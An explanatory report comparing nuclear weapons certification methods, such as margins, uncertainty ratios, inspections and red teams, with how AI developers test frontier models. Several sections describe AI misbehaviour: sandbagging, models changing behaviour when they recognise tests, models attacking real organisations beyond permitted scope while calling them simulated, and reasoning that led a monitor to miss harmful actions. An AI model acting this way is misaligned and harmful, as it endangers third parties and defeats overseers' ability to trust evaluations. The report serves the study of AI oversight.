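In *Nuclear Weapons* (2006), the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes for Congress, examined how the laboratories were applying the method. The report started from a 2003 paper in which the heads of weapons work at Livermore and Los Alamos proposed that experts draw up a "watch list" of the factors most critical to a weapon's performance. The laboratories would have confidence in the weapon only if the margin "significantly" exceeded the uncertainty for every factor, but the paper did not define "significantly".

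The Livermore laboratory started from credible failures, such as those an aged or redesigned part might cause, while Los Alamos divided the explosion into stages and defined a gate for each. Livermore calculated a single ratio for one important failure in the W80, a cruise missile warhead, but admitted that its way of combining uncertainties had limited scientific support. Los Alamos preferred not to calculate single ratios, partly because the Defense Department might think the method more formal than it was.

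Officials at the National Nuclear Security Administration defended these differences, saying that an answer is more credible if two laboratories reach it independently. That is a good argument if the laboratories can tell whether their answers agree. GAO was not convinced that they could, and wanted the laboratories to understand their differences and reconcile them where necessary.

Neither laboratory tried to calculate the probability that a whole warhead would work. A scientific council advising the agency had seen no evidence that anyone could do so from a set of margins and uncertainties, even in principle. The laboratories replied that they checked each factor separately. But a weapon has to pass every gate, so if there were ten gates and each had an independent 99% chance of success, the weapon would work only about 90% of the time. In practice the gates are not independent, because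 a variation in one stage carries over into the next.

GAO's harshest criticism was of how the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA) managed QMU. NNSA had reported that QMU was 10% complete at the end of fiscal year 2004, but its officials could not show how they had measured this. One plan scheduled the main work to run until 2014, while a budget document gave 2010 as the completion date. NNSA replied that the laboratories were already using the method effectively, and GAO revised its report to give them more credit.

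Evidence from the following year supports both sides. According to the National Academies' *QMU and the Annual Assessment Review*, the 2007 assessment explicitly applied the method to only one quantity for each warhead, the yield of the primary. A Sandia representative described his laboratory as "one percent QMU-ized". Yet Los Alamos had used QMU on the W88, a submarine-missile warhead whose high yield for its weight leaves only a small margin in the primary. The analysis led to two design changes that the laboratory expected to increase that margin. Los Alamos also said the method had let it close an investigation open for nine years. Overall, the committee judged QMU sound and valuable but in need of much more work.

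### A score that has to stay low

A warhead's yield must stay above its threshold, while an AI model's score on a test of dangerous ability must stay below its threshold, T. If S is the measured score, the margin becomes M = T − S. The uncertainty, U, now consists of everything that could make the model more capable than its score indicates, or the true threshold lower than T.

No developer appears to have published a calculation of this kind for a frontier model, so the numbers in this example are invented. A model scores 30 on a 100-question hacking test, and the developer believes that a model scoring 60 would be dangerous.

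| Quantity | Points |
| --- | --- |
| Threshold | 60 |
| Measured score | 30 |
| **Margin M** | **30** |
| Incomplete elicitation | 15 |
| Sampling error | 10 |
| Growth before the next test | 10 |
| **Uncertainty U** | **35** |

M/U is 30/35, or about 0.86. The score is half the threshold, but the model's real ability could reach 65, above the threshold, before the next test, so the developer cannot rule out danger.

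The developer can improve the ratio by using more questions, eliciting the model's abilities better or testing more often. Sampling error of about 10 points is normal for a test of this size, and four times as many questions would halve it. Better elicitation may help less than the developer hopes. Suppose that testers improve the model's tools and instructions, its score rises to 38, and they think they are still missing only 3 points. The margin falls to 22 and the uncertainty to 23, for a ratio of 0.96. If the developer also tests twice as often, it needs to allow only 5 points for growth, and the ratio rises to 1.2. That allowance depends on a forecast, however, and AISI's forecasts of hacking ability were too low.

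A developer could also get a better ratio by changing the arithmetic. When errors are independent and equally likely to go either way, statisticians add their squares and take the square root. Here that gives U = 21 and a ratio of about 1.5, so the model would appear to pass. Adding the two errors directly is more honest, because incomplete elicitation can only conceal ability and growth can only add to it, so the developer has no reason to expect them to cancel out.

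Some errors instead make a model seem more capable than it is. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2025), in *International AI Safety Report 2025*, the first update to an assessment by an international group of experts, note that models may have seen test questions during training, and cite a finding that scores can fall by as much as 65% when testers rephrase the questions. A developer that overlooks this may add needless safeguards, but the error will not conceal a danger. None of the allowances in the table covers a model that recognises the test and deliberately does badly.

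The committee's two scenarios also apply to AI. Uncertainty about what a model can do resembles Scenario B, because all copies of the model have the same parameters, so if one can carry out an attack, they all can. Chance variation between attempts resembles Scenario A, but here repetition helps the attacker, who may need only one success.

The logic of the gates is also reversed for AI. A warhead must pass every gate, so one small margin is a problem even if all the others are large. An attacker must also complete every step, so a developer could in theory rule out danger by finding one essential step that the model doesn't help with. The experts Anthropic consulted about biological, chemical and similar weapons said making them often involves such bottlenecks. But this reasoning holds only if the attacker has no other way past the bottleneck, such as an experienced accomplice, and a test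 of the model cannot establish that.

### "Sufficiently far below"

AI developers already reason about margins qualitatively. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) defines a capability threshold as a predefined ability at which a developer considers additional safety measures necessary. Developers use these thresholds because a model's abilities are easier to evaluate than the risk it poses.

Anthropic's *Activating ASL-3 protections* explains the rule the company followed in May 2025. The company had to apply stricter safeguards if a model reached a capability threshold, or if it had not yet determined that the model was "sufficiently far below" the threshold. In effect, a model could go without the stricter safeguards only if its margin below the threshold was large compared with the uncertainty.

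The threshold was the ability to "significantly assist" people with a basic scientific education in obtaining, making or using chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had judged Claude Sonnet 3.7 to be far enough below it. It could not conclude the same about Claude Opus 4, which did clearly better on some of the tests, so it released Opus 4 with the stricter safeguards. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) stresses that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 had crossed the threshold, and might remove the safeguards if it found that the model had not. It adds that determining whether a model has crossed a threshold takes longer as models get closer to it. One would expect this from QMU, since a smaller margin requires a smaller uncertainty.

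According to Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025), Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to write a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. Some had only the internet, while others also had Claude. The consultancy Deloitte graded the plans. *Claude 4*, an online summary of the company's technical documents, gives the scores as 25% ± 13% without the model and 63% ± 13% with Opus 4. The uplift of 2.53 times was below the threshold of 2.8, but Anthropic considered it too close to the threshold to rule out the danger.

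The margin is therefore 0.27. It is unclear from the summary whether ± 13% is the uncertainty in each group's average or the spread between individual participants. In the first case, the uplift is uncertain by roughly 1.4, and M/U is about 0.2. In the second, the uncertainty is about a third of that, and M/U is about 0.6. M/U is below 1 in both cases, so Anthropic's decision was right.

The difference matters more for Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model that Anthropic released at the same time. Its uplift was 1.70, which left a margin of 1.1, and Anthropic said that the model did not approach the threshold. If its group's scores were as uncertain as those for Opus 4, M/U would be barely above 1 on the first reading and above 3 on the second. The committee found the same confusion over the meaning of U in the weapons laboratories.

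OpenAI warned in June 2025 that its models were approaching the High threshold for biology in its framework, and in July it rated a model High. Bengio and colleagues describe the precautionary safeguards that several developers added that year.

### Astra in August and September 2026

In a later case, a developer moved from "cannot rule out" to "reached" in less than four weeks. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, said the company could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity, the level above High. OpenAI paused internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security requirements, while its testers continued to gather evidence. On 18 August, *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) still referred only to preliminary evidence. On 1 September, *Path to Astra* (2026)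 stated that the model had reached the threshold, making it the first to which OpenAI had given that rating.

OpenAI acted on the possibility more than three weeks before it was sure. In QMU terms, M/U was below 1 in August, and by September the company believed that M was no longer positive. The August finding was enough to justify the precautions, and waiting for the second would have left a dangerous model under weaker security.

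The evidence in September came mainly from demonstrations rather than scores. Astra got 100% on a public test of exploiting known flaws, but a perfect score gives no margin because the test cannot measure any greater ability. OpenAI also worried that the model had seen the answers, so it built another test from 20 more recently disclosed flaws. In sessions led by experts, Astra then found and exploited unknown flaws in a well-protected browser and a well-protected operating system. A demonstration like this shows that the model can do the task, so it requires no estimate of elicitation or growth.

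OpenAI still had to judge whether these demonstrations met its definition of the Critical level. One of the two ways to reach that level is to find and exploit flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" without human help. OpenAI did not define "many", and the examples it described came from browser software and one operating system. It made the cautious choice by treating the threshold as reached, but another developer with the same results could have waited for more evidence.

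At release, OpenAI judged that Astra's safeguards reduced the risk sufficiently. It reported that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a test of attempts to get around its restrictions on hacking, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Outsiders could see from these figures that the safeguards had improved, but *Path to Astra* did not specify a minimum acceptable refusal rate, so they could not calculate a margin.

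### Where the AI threshold lies

M means something only if T does. For some tests, developers have set definite numbers. Anthropic published several in its system card for Opus 4, the document that accompanies a new model and reports its evaluations:

| Test | Threshold | Opus 4 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Difficult programming problems, out of 42 | more than 21 solved | 16.6 solved on average |
| Set of AI research tasks | 0.6 | 0.355 |
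| Removing near-duplicates from a file | success in 20% of trials | 33% of trials |

The margins on these tests need interpreting. On the research tasks, Opus 4 scored 0.355, lower than the older Sonnet 3.7, which scored 0.440. Anthropic was still investigating why, and suggested that its testers had mostly tuned the prompts for the older model. If Opus 4 was really at least as capable, its score was at least 0.085 too low, and its margin was at most 0.16 instead of 0.245. On the file task, Opus 4 passed the threshold, and Anthropic concluded that the test could no longer rule out the ability to do a wide range of programming tasks that take people two to eight hours. The model was still below the threshold on the programming problems, which measured the same ability.

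The choice of score can matter as much as the threshold. On a set of creative biology questions, Opus 4 scored 0.45 on average and 0.81 when Anthropic took the best of 30 attempts at each question. Anthropic preferred the average because it reasoned that an attacker could not tell which answers were right. That is sensible for questions whose answers are hard to check. For hacking, the best of many attempts would be the better measure, because an attacker can see at once whether an attempt has worked.

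All these numbers are thresholds on proxies. Nobody has shown that a model becomes dangerous at 0.6 on a set of research tasks, or that an uplift of 2.8 on a written plan corresponds to a dangerous one in a laboratory. Ho and Berg's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* examines this question for the tests behind the decision on Opus 4. If a developer reports only the distance from a proxy's threshold, its U omits the uncertainty about whether the threshold is in the right place.

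This doubt is probably much greater for AI than for warheads, because a warhead's output drops steeply below its threshold. JASON admits that the minimum acceptable output of its engine is somewhat arbitrary, but the drop is so steep that requiring 50% or 90% of full power hardly changes the spark needed. If the harm that a model can do rises gradually with its ability, a small disagreement about what counts as "significant" help can move the threshold a long way. Anthropic's system card says there is no "bright line" at which models that can do AI research on their own become concerning. If reasonable people would put the threshold in the invented hacking example anywhere between 40 and 60, U rises from 35 to 55 and the ratio falls to about 0.55.

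Tasks with many steps may have something like a cliff, because a small gain in reliability at each step can greatly raise the chance of completing the whole task. A threshold that specified the reliability of each step would therefore be fairly sharp, but Anthropic's threshold for weapons and OpenAI's for hacking do not specify it.

Companies also set different thresholds. According to Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, the published thresholds vary so much that outsiders have difficulty checking whether a model has crossed one or comparing companies' requirements. For misuse in hacking and biology, they propose deriving a common threshold from the harm expected from a model, given the ways it could cause harm and how the developer releases it. For AI that automates AI research, they would base the threshold on the observed pace of progress instead.

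Deriving thresholds from expected harm would let people use evidence to argue about what T should be. T would still be imprecise, because estimates of harm depend on data that hardly exist, and Anterola and colleagues acknowledge gaps in the evidence. But U would at least include the doubt about T explicitly. Developers can publish their own estimates of incomplete elicitation, sampling error and expected growth beside each score without waiting for a common threshold. Outsiders could then challenge each number, which they cannot do when a developer says only that a model is "sufficiently far below" a threshold.

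## AI systems that can recognise a test

An AI model responds to everything in its input, including signs that it is being tested, and those signs may change what it does. Stockpile stewardship doesn't face this problem, because a warhead behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it.

Ordinary engineering has a precedent for systems that recognise a test. In September 2015 the US Environmental Protection Agency announced that Volkswagen had sold diesel cars with software that detected official emissions tests. The software turned the emission controls fully on during a test and turned them down on the road, where the cars emitted up to 40 times the permitted amount of nitrogen oxides. The laboratory measurements were accurate, but only for how the cars ran during a test. Researchers at West Virginia University had exposed the discrepancy by putting instruments in the cars and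 driving them on ordinary roads.

Volkswagen's engineers deliberately wrote the software that detected emissions tests, and investigators could look for it in the code. An AI model may learn to behave differently under test without anyone intending it, and its parameters contain no readable instruction that would reveal this.

### Awareness and underperformance

*EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) defines evaluation awareness as the capability to distinguish a test from real use. A model may recognise a test without saying so, or say so without changing its behaviour. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) therefore treats recognising a test, saying so and acting on it as separate.

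Researchers call it sandbagging when a model deliberately does worse on a test than it could. A model can sandbag without working out for itself that it is being tested, since a person could instruct it to do badly on certain questions. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic flags gaps in AI guardrails as models grow more capable*, Anthropic's 2026 Risk Report covers both this case and that of a model that chooses to underperform, perhaps to improve its chances of release or to reduce the monitoring it faces.

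Deliberate underperformance makes tests of ability unreliable. In the invented hacking example, a model that could score 65 but deliberately scores 30 appears to have a margin of 30 points, and a longer test would only measure the false score more precisely. Awareness on its own is a bigger problem for tests of how a model tends to behave. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would in real use, or worse if it concludes that nobody can get hurt. Most of the measurements researchers published in 2026 concern awareness and are little help in estimating how often models underperform on purpose.

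### How researchers measure awareness

The simplest way to check whether a model can recognise a test is to show it the record of a conversation and ask whether it came from one. The first systematic study, in 2025, did this with 1,000 records and nine models, according to The Decoder's *AI models can spot when they're being tested and act differently*. The score is the chance that a model rates a randomly chosen test as more test-like than a randomly chosen real conversation, so guessing gives 0.5. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 0.83 overall. On records of AI agents at work, it scored 0.95 and human reviewers scored 0.996.

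Li and colleagues, two of whom work at AISI, tested 12 models on 746 records. Scores ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and the newest model from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google did better than its predecessors. The two studies used different records and questions, so their scores aren't directly comparable. Question wording that worked well for one model could lower another's score by up to 0.08. Li and colleagues regard their results as an upper limit on awareness, since a model that can't recognise a test when asked is unlikely to do so unprompted. But this assumes that the models answer honestly, which nobody has checked.

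A model with a score of 0.89 still makes many errors. Suppose it mistakes one test in five for real use and misbehaves each time. If its errors are independent, 20 tests have about a 99% chance of exposing it. Testers lose this protection if the model behaves well whenever it is unsure. In the 2025 study, however, models guessed "test" too often, so such a model would also behave well in much of real use.

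Another method is to count how often models mention being tested in their written reasoning, the notes they produce before answering or acting. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, first saw this unprompted in Claude 3.7 Sonnet, in 1% or 2% of cases. In work that Apollo and OpenAI published in September 2025, the rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. Apollo's head describes both results in a talk, *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025). The rate doesn't always rise from one model to the next. Forkast reports that Apollo found such remarks in 43% of samples from a preliminary version of GPT-5.5, but in 16% of samples from GPT-5.6 Sol.

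Some tests rarely prompt these remarks. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues* (2026), 11 of 15 models treated the task as a test less than 5% of the time under every condition. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) also reports extremely low rates, but warns that models were probably sometimes aware they were being tested without writing it down.

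Researchers can look for silent awareness in a model's activations, the numbers that pass through the network as it processes text. Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026), in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, did this for six models whose parameters are public:

1. They took 16 pairs of prompts from an earlier study. In each pair, one prompt told the model that it was talking to a real user and the other that it was talking to an AI evaluator.
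2. They subtracted the activations for one prompt from those for the other and averaged the differences, which gave a direction in the space of possible activations.
3. They measured how far the activations for new prompts lay along this direction.

The internal measure separated test questions from real conversations with a score above 0.7 in all six models, at the layer where it worked best. But at least 93.9% of each model's answers to a test of honesty contained no sign that the model knew it was being tested, and the internal measure hardly predicted which answers would contain one. Either the models often recognise tests without saying so, or the measure partly picks up something else, such as the style of test questions. A score just above 0.7 at the best of many layers is consistent with both explanations.

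In Anthropic's automated audits, an investigator with tools for reading the model's activations reviews each record, and an AI judge rates whether awareness of the test shaped a concrete choice. The judge found that it did in 32% of records for Claude Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. Writing under a username, cheema (2026) reports these figures in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* and objects that Anthropic gave little or no estimate of how much the behaviour changed, or in which direction.

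### Whether awareness changes behaviour

Some experiments support the common expectation that a model behaves better when it knows it is being tested. According to Hobbhahn, covert misbehaviour increased when researchers removed signs of this awareness from models and decreased when they inserted them. This is stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed the awareness themselves.

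*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes a small independent experiment in which two Claude models faced a task that tempted them to cheat, with and without a line saying that it was part of a benchmark. The line reduced cheating from 34% to 7% for Fable 5.2, but only from 57% to 53% for Fable 5.1. peralice had only a couple of days for this work and calls it very tentative.

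OpenAI found the opposite when it compared a safety test with similar situations in records from its programming tool. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) examined how six models responded to warnings they came across during long tasks. All six respected warnings less often in the test, by 10.2 to 37.4 percentage points, according to Infobae's *OpenAI admitió que sus modelos de IA detectan cuándo los evalúan* (2026). The models mentioned being tested in 57.0% to 83.7% of the test cases and in 4.6% to 23.5% of the real ones.

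The models' guesses about the test's purpose probably explain much of this gap. Models succeeded 61.3% of the time when they correctly guessed that the test was about respecting warnings, but only 22.8% when they guessed that it was about resisting malicious instructions planted in their material, presumably because they mistook the warning for one of those instructions. In a follow-up experiment, Hsu and Arnesen found that telling the models only that they were being evaluated made no significant difference, while telling them the right or wrong purpose changed the results substantially in opposite directions. The test cases matched the real ones only approximately, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

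A model may also do more harm if it concludes that its surroundings are fake. After the 2026 incidents, Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that a model could solve only by going outside the permitted scope. Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1. In every harmful run, the model had described at least part of the situation as fake. The model was right, which makes it hard to know what these models would do if they believed the people and systems were real.

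*A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026), however, cites a study in which reasoning models behaved much the same whether or not they said they were being tested. Awareness changes behaviour in some models and some tests, but the direction of the change depends on what the model takes the test to be about and whether it thinks anyone could be harmed. Testers therefore can't correct for awareness by adjusting their results by a fixed amount.

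### What a pass is worth

Suppose that 10% of systems are dangerous and that safe ones always pass the test. Let m be the share of dangerous systems that pass. After a pass, the chance that the system is dangerous is

P(dangerous | pass) = 0.1m / (0.1m + 0.9)

| Dangerous systems that pass | Chance of danger after a pass |
| --- | --- |
| 20% | 2.2% |
| 50% | 5.3% |
| 90% | 9.1% |
| 100% | 10% |

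If dangerous systems pass a test only 20% of the time, a pass reduces the chance that a system is dangerous to about a fifth of what it was. If they pass 90% of the time, the developer learns little from a pass.

Repeating a test helps little if some dangerous systems can recognise it. If each dangerous system passes 20% of the time and the results are independent, ten passes in a row reduce the chance of danger to about 1 in 88 million. But if half of the dangerous systems recognise every test and always pass, while the rest still pass 20% of the time, one pass leaves a 6.3% chance of danger and ten leave 5.3%. More tests barely reduce it further, because almost all the dangerous systems that still pass are ones that recognise tests. The 3/n bound also fails here, because it assumes that the trials resemble real use.

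In this example, a failure proves that a system is dangerous. OpenAI's comparison suggests that in practice a failure may also be misleading, because a model may ignore a warning in a test but respect a similar one in real use.

Evaluation awareness weakens the thresholds that developers use to decide on safeguards, as IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* points out. According to Heidari and colleagues, an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of a frontier model's alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends) because the model mentioned being tested so often that the results were unreliable.

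### The audit that gave no warning

In September 2026 Anthropic published a detailed assessment of the incidents in which its models had broken into real organisations. It had by then found a fourth. The company said its auditing before release had not revealed misalignment this severe. It identified two faults in the models: recklessness, meaning a willingness to do harm in pursuit of a narrow task, and biased reasoning, in which a model explains away evidence that should have made it stop.

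Mythos 5 showed the second fault most clearly. During its incident, its written reasoning generally described the internet as a simulation. Anthropic later showed separate copies of Mythos 5 the same evidence one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. The model in the incident had clearly identified only about 1% as real. It could therefore recognise the real internet, but hardly ever did so during its task. This is roughly the reverse of evaluation awareness, since the model treated real systems as part of a test.

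Anthropic also replayed key moments with stronger signs that the systems were real. At one of these moments, the signs made Mythos 5 more likely to acknowledge that the systems might be real (from about 11% to 88% of the time), but it went ahead about as often as before. Only an unambiguous statement that it was on the public internet stopped it from uploading its malicious software there, so its stated doubts were a poor guide to what it would do.

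The auditors had missed this partly because they had never tried a hacking exercise that mixed signs of simulation with signs of reality and had no permitted solution. Anthropic found no attempt to evade oversight in the incidents, so the lack of warning is evidence of a gap in the tests and does not show that Mythos 5 deceived its auditors.

Anthropic trained two versions of Mythos 5, one without some of the exercises meant to teach the model to respect boundaries. That version did slightly worse on the alignment tests, but the difference was within the normal variation between training runs. Employees found that version much more usable, so Anthropic chose it. The company now calls leaving out the exercises a mistake. In QMU terms, the measured difference was smaller than the uncertainty, so the tests could not show whether the chosen version was worse.

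### Realistic tests and real conversations

One remedy is to make tests harder to recognise. Business Standard reports that Anthropic now bases some scenarios on real internal records and supports them with realistic infrastructure. But OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* warns that a test environment that seemed realistic to one generation of models may look artificial to the next, because more capable models notice smaller inconsistencies. Testers therefore have to keep making their tests more realistic, and can never be sure whether a model has stopped recognising them or has only stopped saying so.

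OpenAI's method of replaying old conversations starts with text from real users. Williams and colleagues designed it partly to avoid evaluation awareness, but any tool the model uses during the replay has to be simulated, and mistakes in the simulation can reveal the test. The older part of the conversation may also contain traces of the model that wrote it. When Li and colleagues replaced up to the last nine messages of real conversations, the original model's identity still affected how realistic the conversations seemed to other models.

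Hsu and Arnesen's comparison with real use is the closest equivalent to driving the Volkswagens on ordinary roads. It revealed a gap that further laboratory testing would not have shown. Models that did better in the test also tended to do better in real use, so the test was still useful for ranking them. But developers can make this comparison only once a model is in use, and only for behaviour common enough to appear in the records, which rules out a catastrophic action that a model might take once.

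### Written reasoning and internal states

Testers can also examine how a model reached its answer. The model's written reasoning is the easiest evidence to use. In several of the incidents it showed plainly what the model was trying to do, but it is less reliable as evidence of what the model knew. In July Anthropic said that its models appeared to have attacked real targets because they believed the targets were simulated. It later withdrew that explanation, which had relied too much on what the models wrote.

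Written reasoning can also mislead an automated monitor. Anthropic reviewed the Mythos 5 incident with one of its monitors, a separate AI model that checks records after the fact. The monitor flagged only about 1% of the actions, because it accepted the model's claims that everything was simulated and concluded that no harm was being done. When Anthropic gave it only the actions and their results, without the reasoning, it flagged about half. By contrast, the reasoning helped in the incident involving Anthropic's internal research model, where the monitor caught the harm only because the model had written about it.

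The reasoning of newer models may be less informative. *GPT 6 Astra the system card alignment and what comes next*, a commentary on OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra, refers to "severe problems with monitorability", meaning that the model is harder to oversee by reading its reasoning.

Researchers can alter a model's activations instead of relying only on what it writes. According to *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, one group trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its activations so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. If this worked reliably, testers would no longer need to imitate the real world perfectly. But testers need access to the model's internals, which outsiders often lack, and too large an adjustment damages the model. One of the models that Heidari and colleagues adjusted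 started returning empty answers.

Anthropic's assessment included readings of Mythos 5's internal activations, which gave weak signs that the model sometimes overstated its confidence. One of the tools used translates activations into ordinary sentences, which can include invented details. The company says it still trusts the model's written reasoning and answers to follow-up questions more than these readings, mainly because researchers have more experience interpreting them. Nobody has a theory of what a given activation should look like in an honest model, whereas physicists can calculate what a sensor in a nuclear test should have recorded.

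### Audits tried on known flaws

Auditors can estimate m, the share of dangerous systems that pass, only by trying their methods on models they already know to be flawed. This is the nearest thing in AI to validating a weapon code against a past explosion, because the auditors know the right answer in advance.

Anthropic already had such a model, the variant of Claude Opus 4.8 that it had trained to cheat. In a simplified simulation of the events at Hugging Face, this variant carried out the attack in 38% of runs (error range roughly 26% to 52%), while eight production models never did. At that rate, ten runs would include at least one attack more than 99% of the time, so this test can detect a model with that particular fault.

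But Mythos 5 was one of the eight models that scored zero, and it had already attacked real systems in a separate incident. A clean result on this test is therefore weak evidence about other kinds of misbehaviour. The flawed variant could also have passed a different audit. According to *Mysteries Of AI Generalization*, a commentary on the experiment, the variant did no worse than the ordinary Opus on alignment tasks unrelated to hacking or grading, unless researchers told it that it would be graded and made the grader visible.

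One flawed model is also far too few to estimate m. By the 3/n bound, auditors would need about 30 such models to show that m is below 10%, and the planted flaws would have to resemble those that arise by accident. Planting a flaw is much easier than reproducing one that nobody understands. Anthropic, for example, investigated the training of Mythos 5 and did not find a definite root cause for its biased reasoning.

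The trials are more informative if one team plants the flaw and another searches for it without knowing what it is. Auditors who know the flaw can keep adjusting their test until it detects the flaw, which is closer to calibrating the test than to validating it. The exercises that Anthropic built after the incidents, and has since added to its testing before release, are also closer to calibration. Mythos 5 did badly on them, but Anthropic had designed them to reproduce what Mythos 5 and other models had already done.

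The flawed models also have to be at least as good at recognising tests as the model under audit. An audit that catches a planted flaw in an older model may miss the same flaw in a newer one that recognises the audit. Developers would therefore have to repeat the trials with each new generation of models, whereas physicists can still use the record of a 1960s explosion.

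## Inspection, independent review and certification

Each year the directors of the three weapons laboratories and the commander of US Strategic Command tell the president whether the country needs a nuclear test to be sure of its arsenal. They draw on simulation codes, partial experiments, calculated margins and what inspectors find when they take weapons apart. AI developers also monitor their systems in use, write reports and let outsiders examine the systems, but the developers mostly set the terms themselves.

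### Taking warheads apart

Every year the military returns about ten randomly chosen warheads of each type, and technicians at the Pantex plant in Texas take them apart. The figure of ten comes from an archived Los Alamos National Laboratory page, *A Flexible Defense*, and may be out of date. Pantex sends selected parts to Los Alamos and other sites, which test some of them to destruction. Engineers also fly versions of the weapons without nuclear material on the missiles or in the bombs that would carry the real ones. NNSA's *The U.S. Nuclear Weapons Stockpile* counts these flights among the most important sources of data for the assessment.

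Inspecting ten warheads is more likely to uncover a common fault than a rare one. If a fraction f of a large stockpile has the fault and inspectors always notice it, the chance of finding it among n randomly chosen warheads is 1 − (1 − f)^n.

| Share of warheads with the fault | Found within 1 year | Within 3 years | Within 10 years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 50% | 99.9% | nearly 100% | nearly 100% |
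| 10% | 65% | 96% | nearly 100% |
| 1% | 10% | 26% | 63% |

Inspectors should soon notice ageing that affects most weapons of a type, but a manufacturing mistake in a few could stay hidden for decades. A fault in 1% of the warheads would hardly weaken the arsenal, though it could still matter if it made an accident more likely.

When inspectors find something that might affect safety or performance, the laboratory may open a significant finding investigation to establish the cause, how many weapons have the fault and whether it matters. In a 2007 report on the yearly assessment, GAO said that Pantex had fallen behind with its inspections, which limited how fully the laboratories could assess the weapons.

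The nearest AI counterpart to warhead inspection is monitoring after release. All copies of a model are identical, so the developer samples conversations instead of copies. It has far more to sample than weapons inspectors do because customers use the model constantly. OpenAI did this kind of inspection when it compared its forecasts with real conversations. But the developer holds the records, decides what to look for and usually decides what to publish. A developer that has released its model as a file can't see how people use their copies, whereas the military can recall any warhead.

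### Reports by the people responsible

The laboratory responsible for a warhead's nuclear parts writes a yearly report on the warhead with Sandia. *The Annual Assessment Reporting Process* (Shalles, 2020) describes how Los Alamos does this. The report's writers perform no calculations or experiments specially for it. They summarise the year's inspections, investigations, simulations and changes to the weapon, and say whether they need a nuclear test to keep the weapon certified. The report goes through three main drafts between March and July, and the second goes to Livermore, Sandia, NNSA and a joint group of military and civilian officials for comment.

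Each report also gives the weapon's reliability, the probability that it will produce its specified yield at the target. Sandia calculates this by combining statistics on the non-nuclear parts, which it can test in quantity, with the design laboratory's judgement of the nuclear parts. According to GAO, NNSA instructs the laboratories not to use the reports to argue for particular upgrades or new facilities.

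Laboratory officials told GAO that a director certifies a weapon once, by establishing that it meets its military requirements, and that it stays certified until somebody withdraws the certification or retires the weapon. The yearly assessment determines whether the weapon still meets the standard it met when it was certified, so the officials consider the common name for the process, "annual certification," wrong. Because the certification doesn't expire, a late or inconclusive assessment doesn't take a weapon out of service.

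Like the weapons reports, a developer's system card is written by the people who built the system. It has the advantage of being public, while the weapons reports are classified. But it contains mostly results, and readers have to work out for themselves whether those results justify releasing the model.

A safety case is meant to fill that gap. It is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. For example, a developer might claim that releasing a model will not give hackers serious help. It would then need evidence that its filters stop nearly all harmful requests, that its monitors catch most of the rest, and that nobody can steal the model and run it without these safeguards. A critic could challenge each of these claims separately.

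OpenAI's September 2026 announcement about Astra had some of these elements, but in a full safety case, the company would also have to state what refusal rate would have been too low, and why.

Nuclear power regulators have long expected operators to make such an argument. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works, one of which proposes applying the same principle to AI under the name "affirmative safety". Developers would have to show that their activities keep certain risks below limits set in advance. Like Miotti's proposal to make developers prove safety before training, this would work only if somebody knew how to show that an AI system is safe.

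### Red teams and rival laboratories

The law requires each laboratory director to appoint a "red team", including experts from both other laboratories, to challenge the assessment. GAO found that red team members could interview staff without telling managers first, and that some were retired employees, which officials thought made them more independent. But the teams had no budgets of their own and could not run experiments. They could only question the people who had the data and make recommendations to the director. At Los Alamos their findings went to the director and senior weapons managers, while the other two laboratories shared them more widely.

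The two design laboratories also assess each other's weapons. Four Livermore teams examine the weapons Los Alamos is responsible for: the B61 bomb and the W76, W78 and W88 warheads. These teams are stronger critics than the red teams because the law gives them access to inspection and test data for the whole stockpile and requires them to do their own calculations and experiments. They brief the Los Alamos director in August, before he signs his letter to Washington. But in the calendar Shalles describes, their written reports arrive only in December, more than two months after he signs. The law requires red teams but only allows NNSA to set up teams of this kind.

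Miller, who received these reviews when he ran Livermore, says that they came from true peers who had done independent work and offered other points of view. He adds that there may be several assessments of the stockpile but only one set of data, which everyone responsible for the weapons reviews each year. Sharing data lets reviewers debate what it means without first settling the facts, but the same omission can mislead them all. If a fault calls for a nuclear test, and each of the four officials who write to the president has an independent 80% chance of recognising this, all four will miss it only once in 625 times. If the fault has left no trace in the shared data, all four will miss it every time.

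Outside reviewers of AI models rarely get comparable access. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had only six days and the transcripts that OpenAI gave them. AISI comes closer to the Livermore teams because it can run independent experiments on cyber ranges it builds itself, but it too needs the developer's cooperation to test an unreleased model. An outside evaluator can decline to give an opinion, as one did when a model kept mentioning that it was being tested, but the developer still decides whether to release the model.

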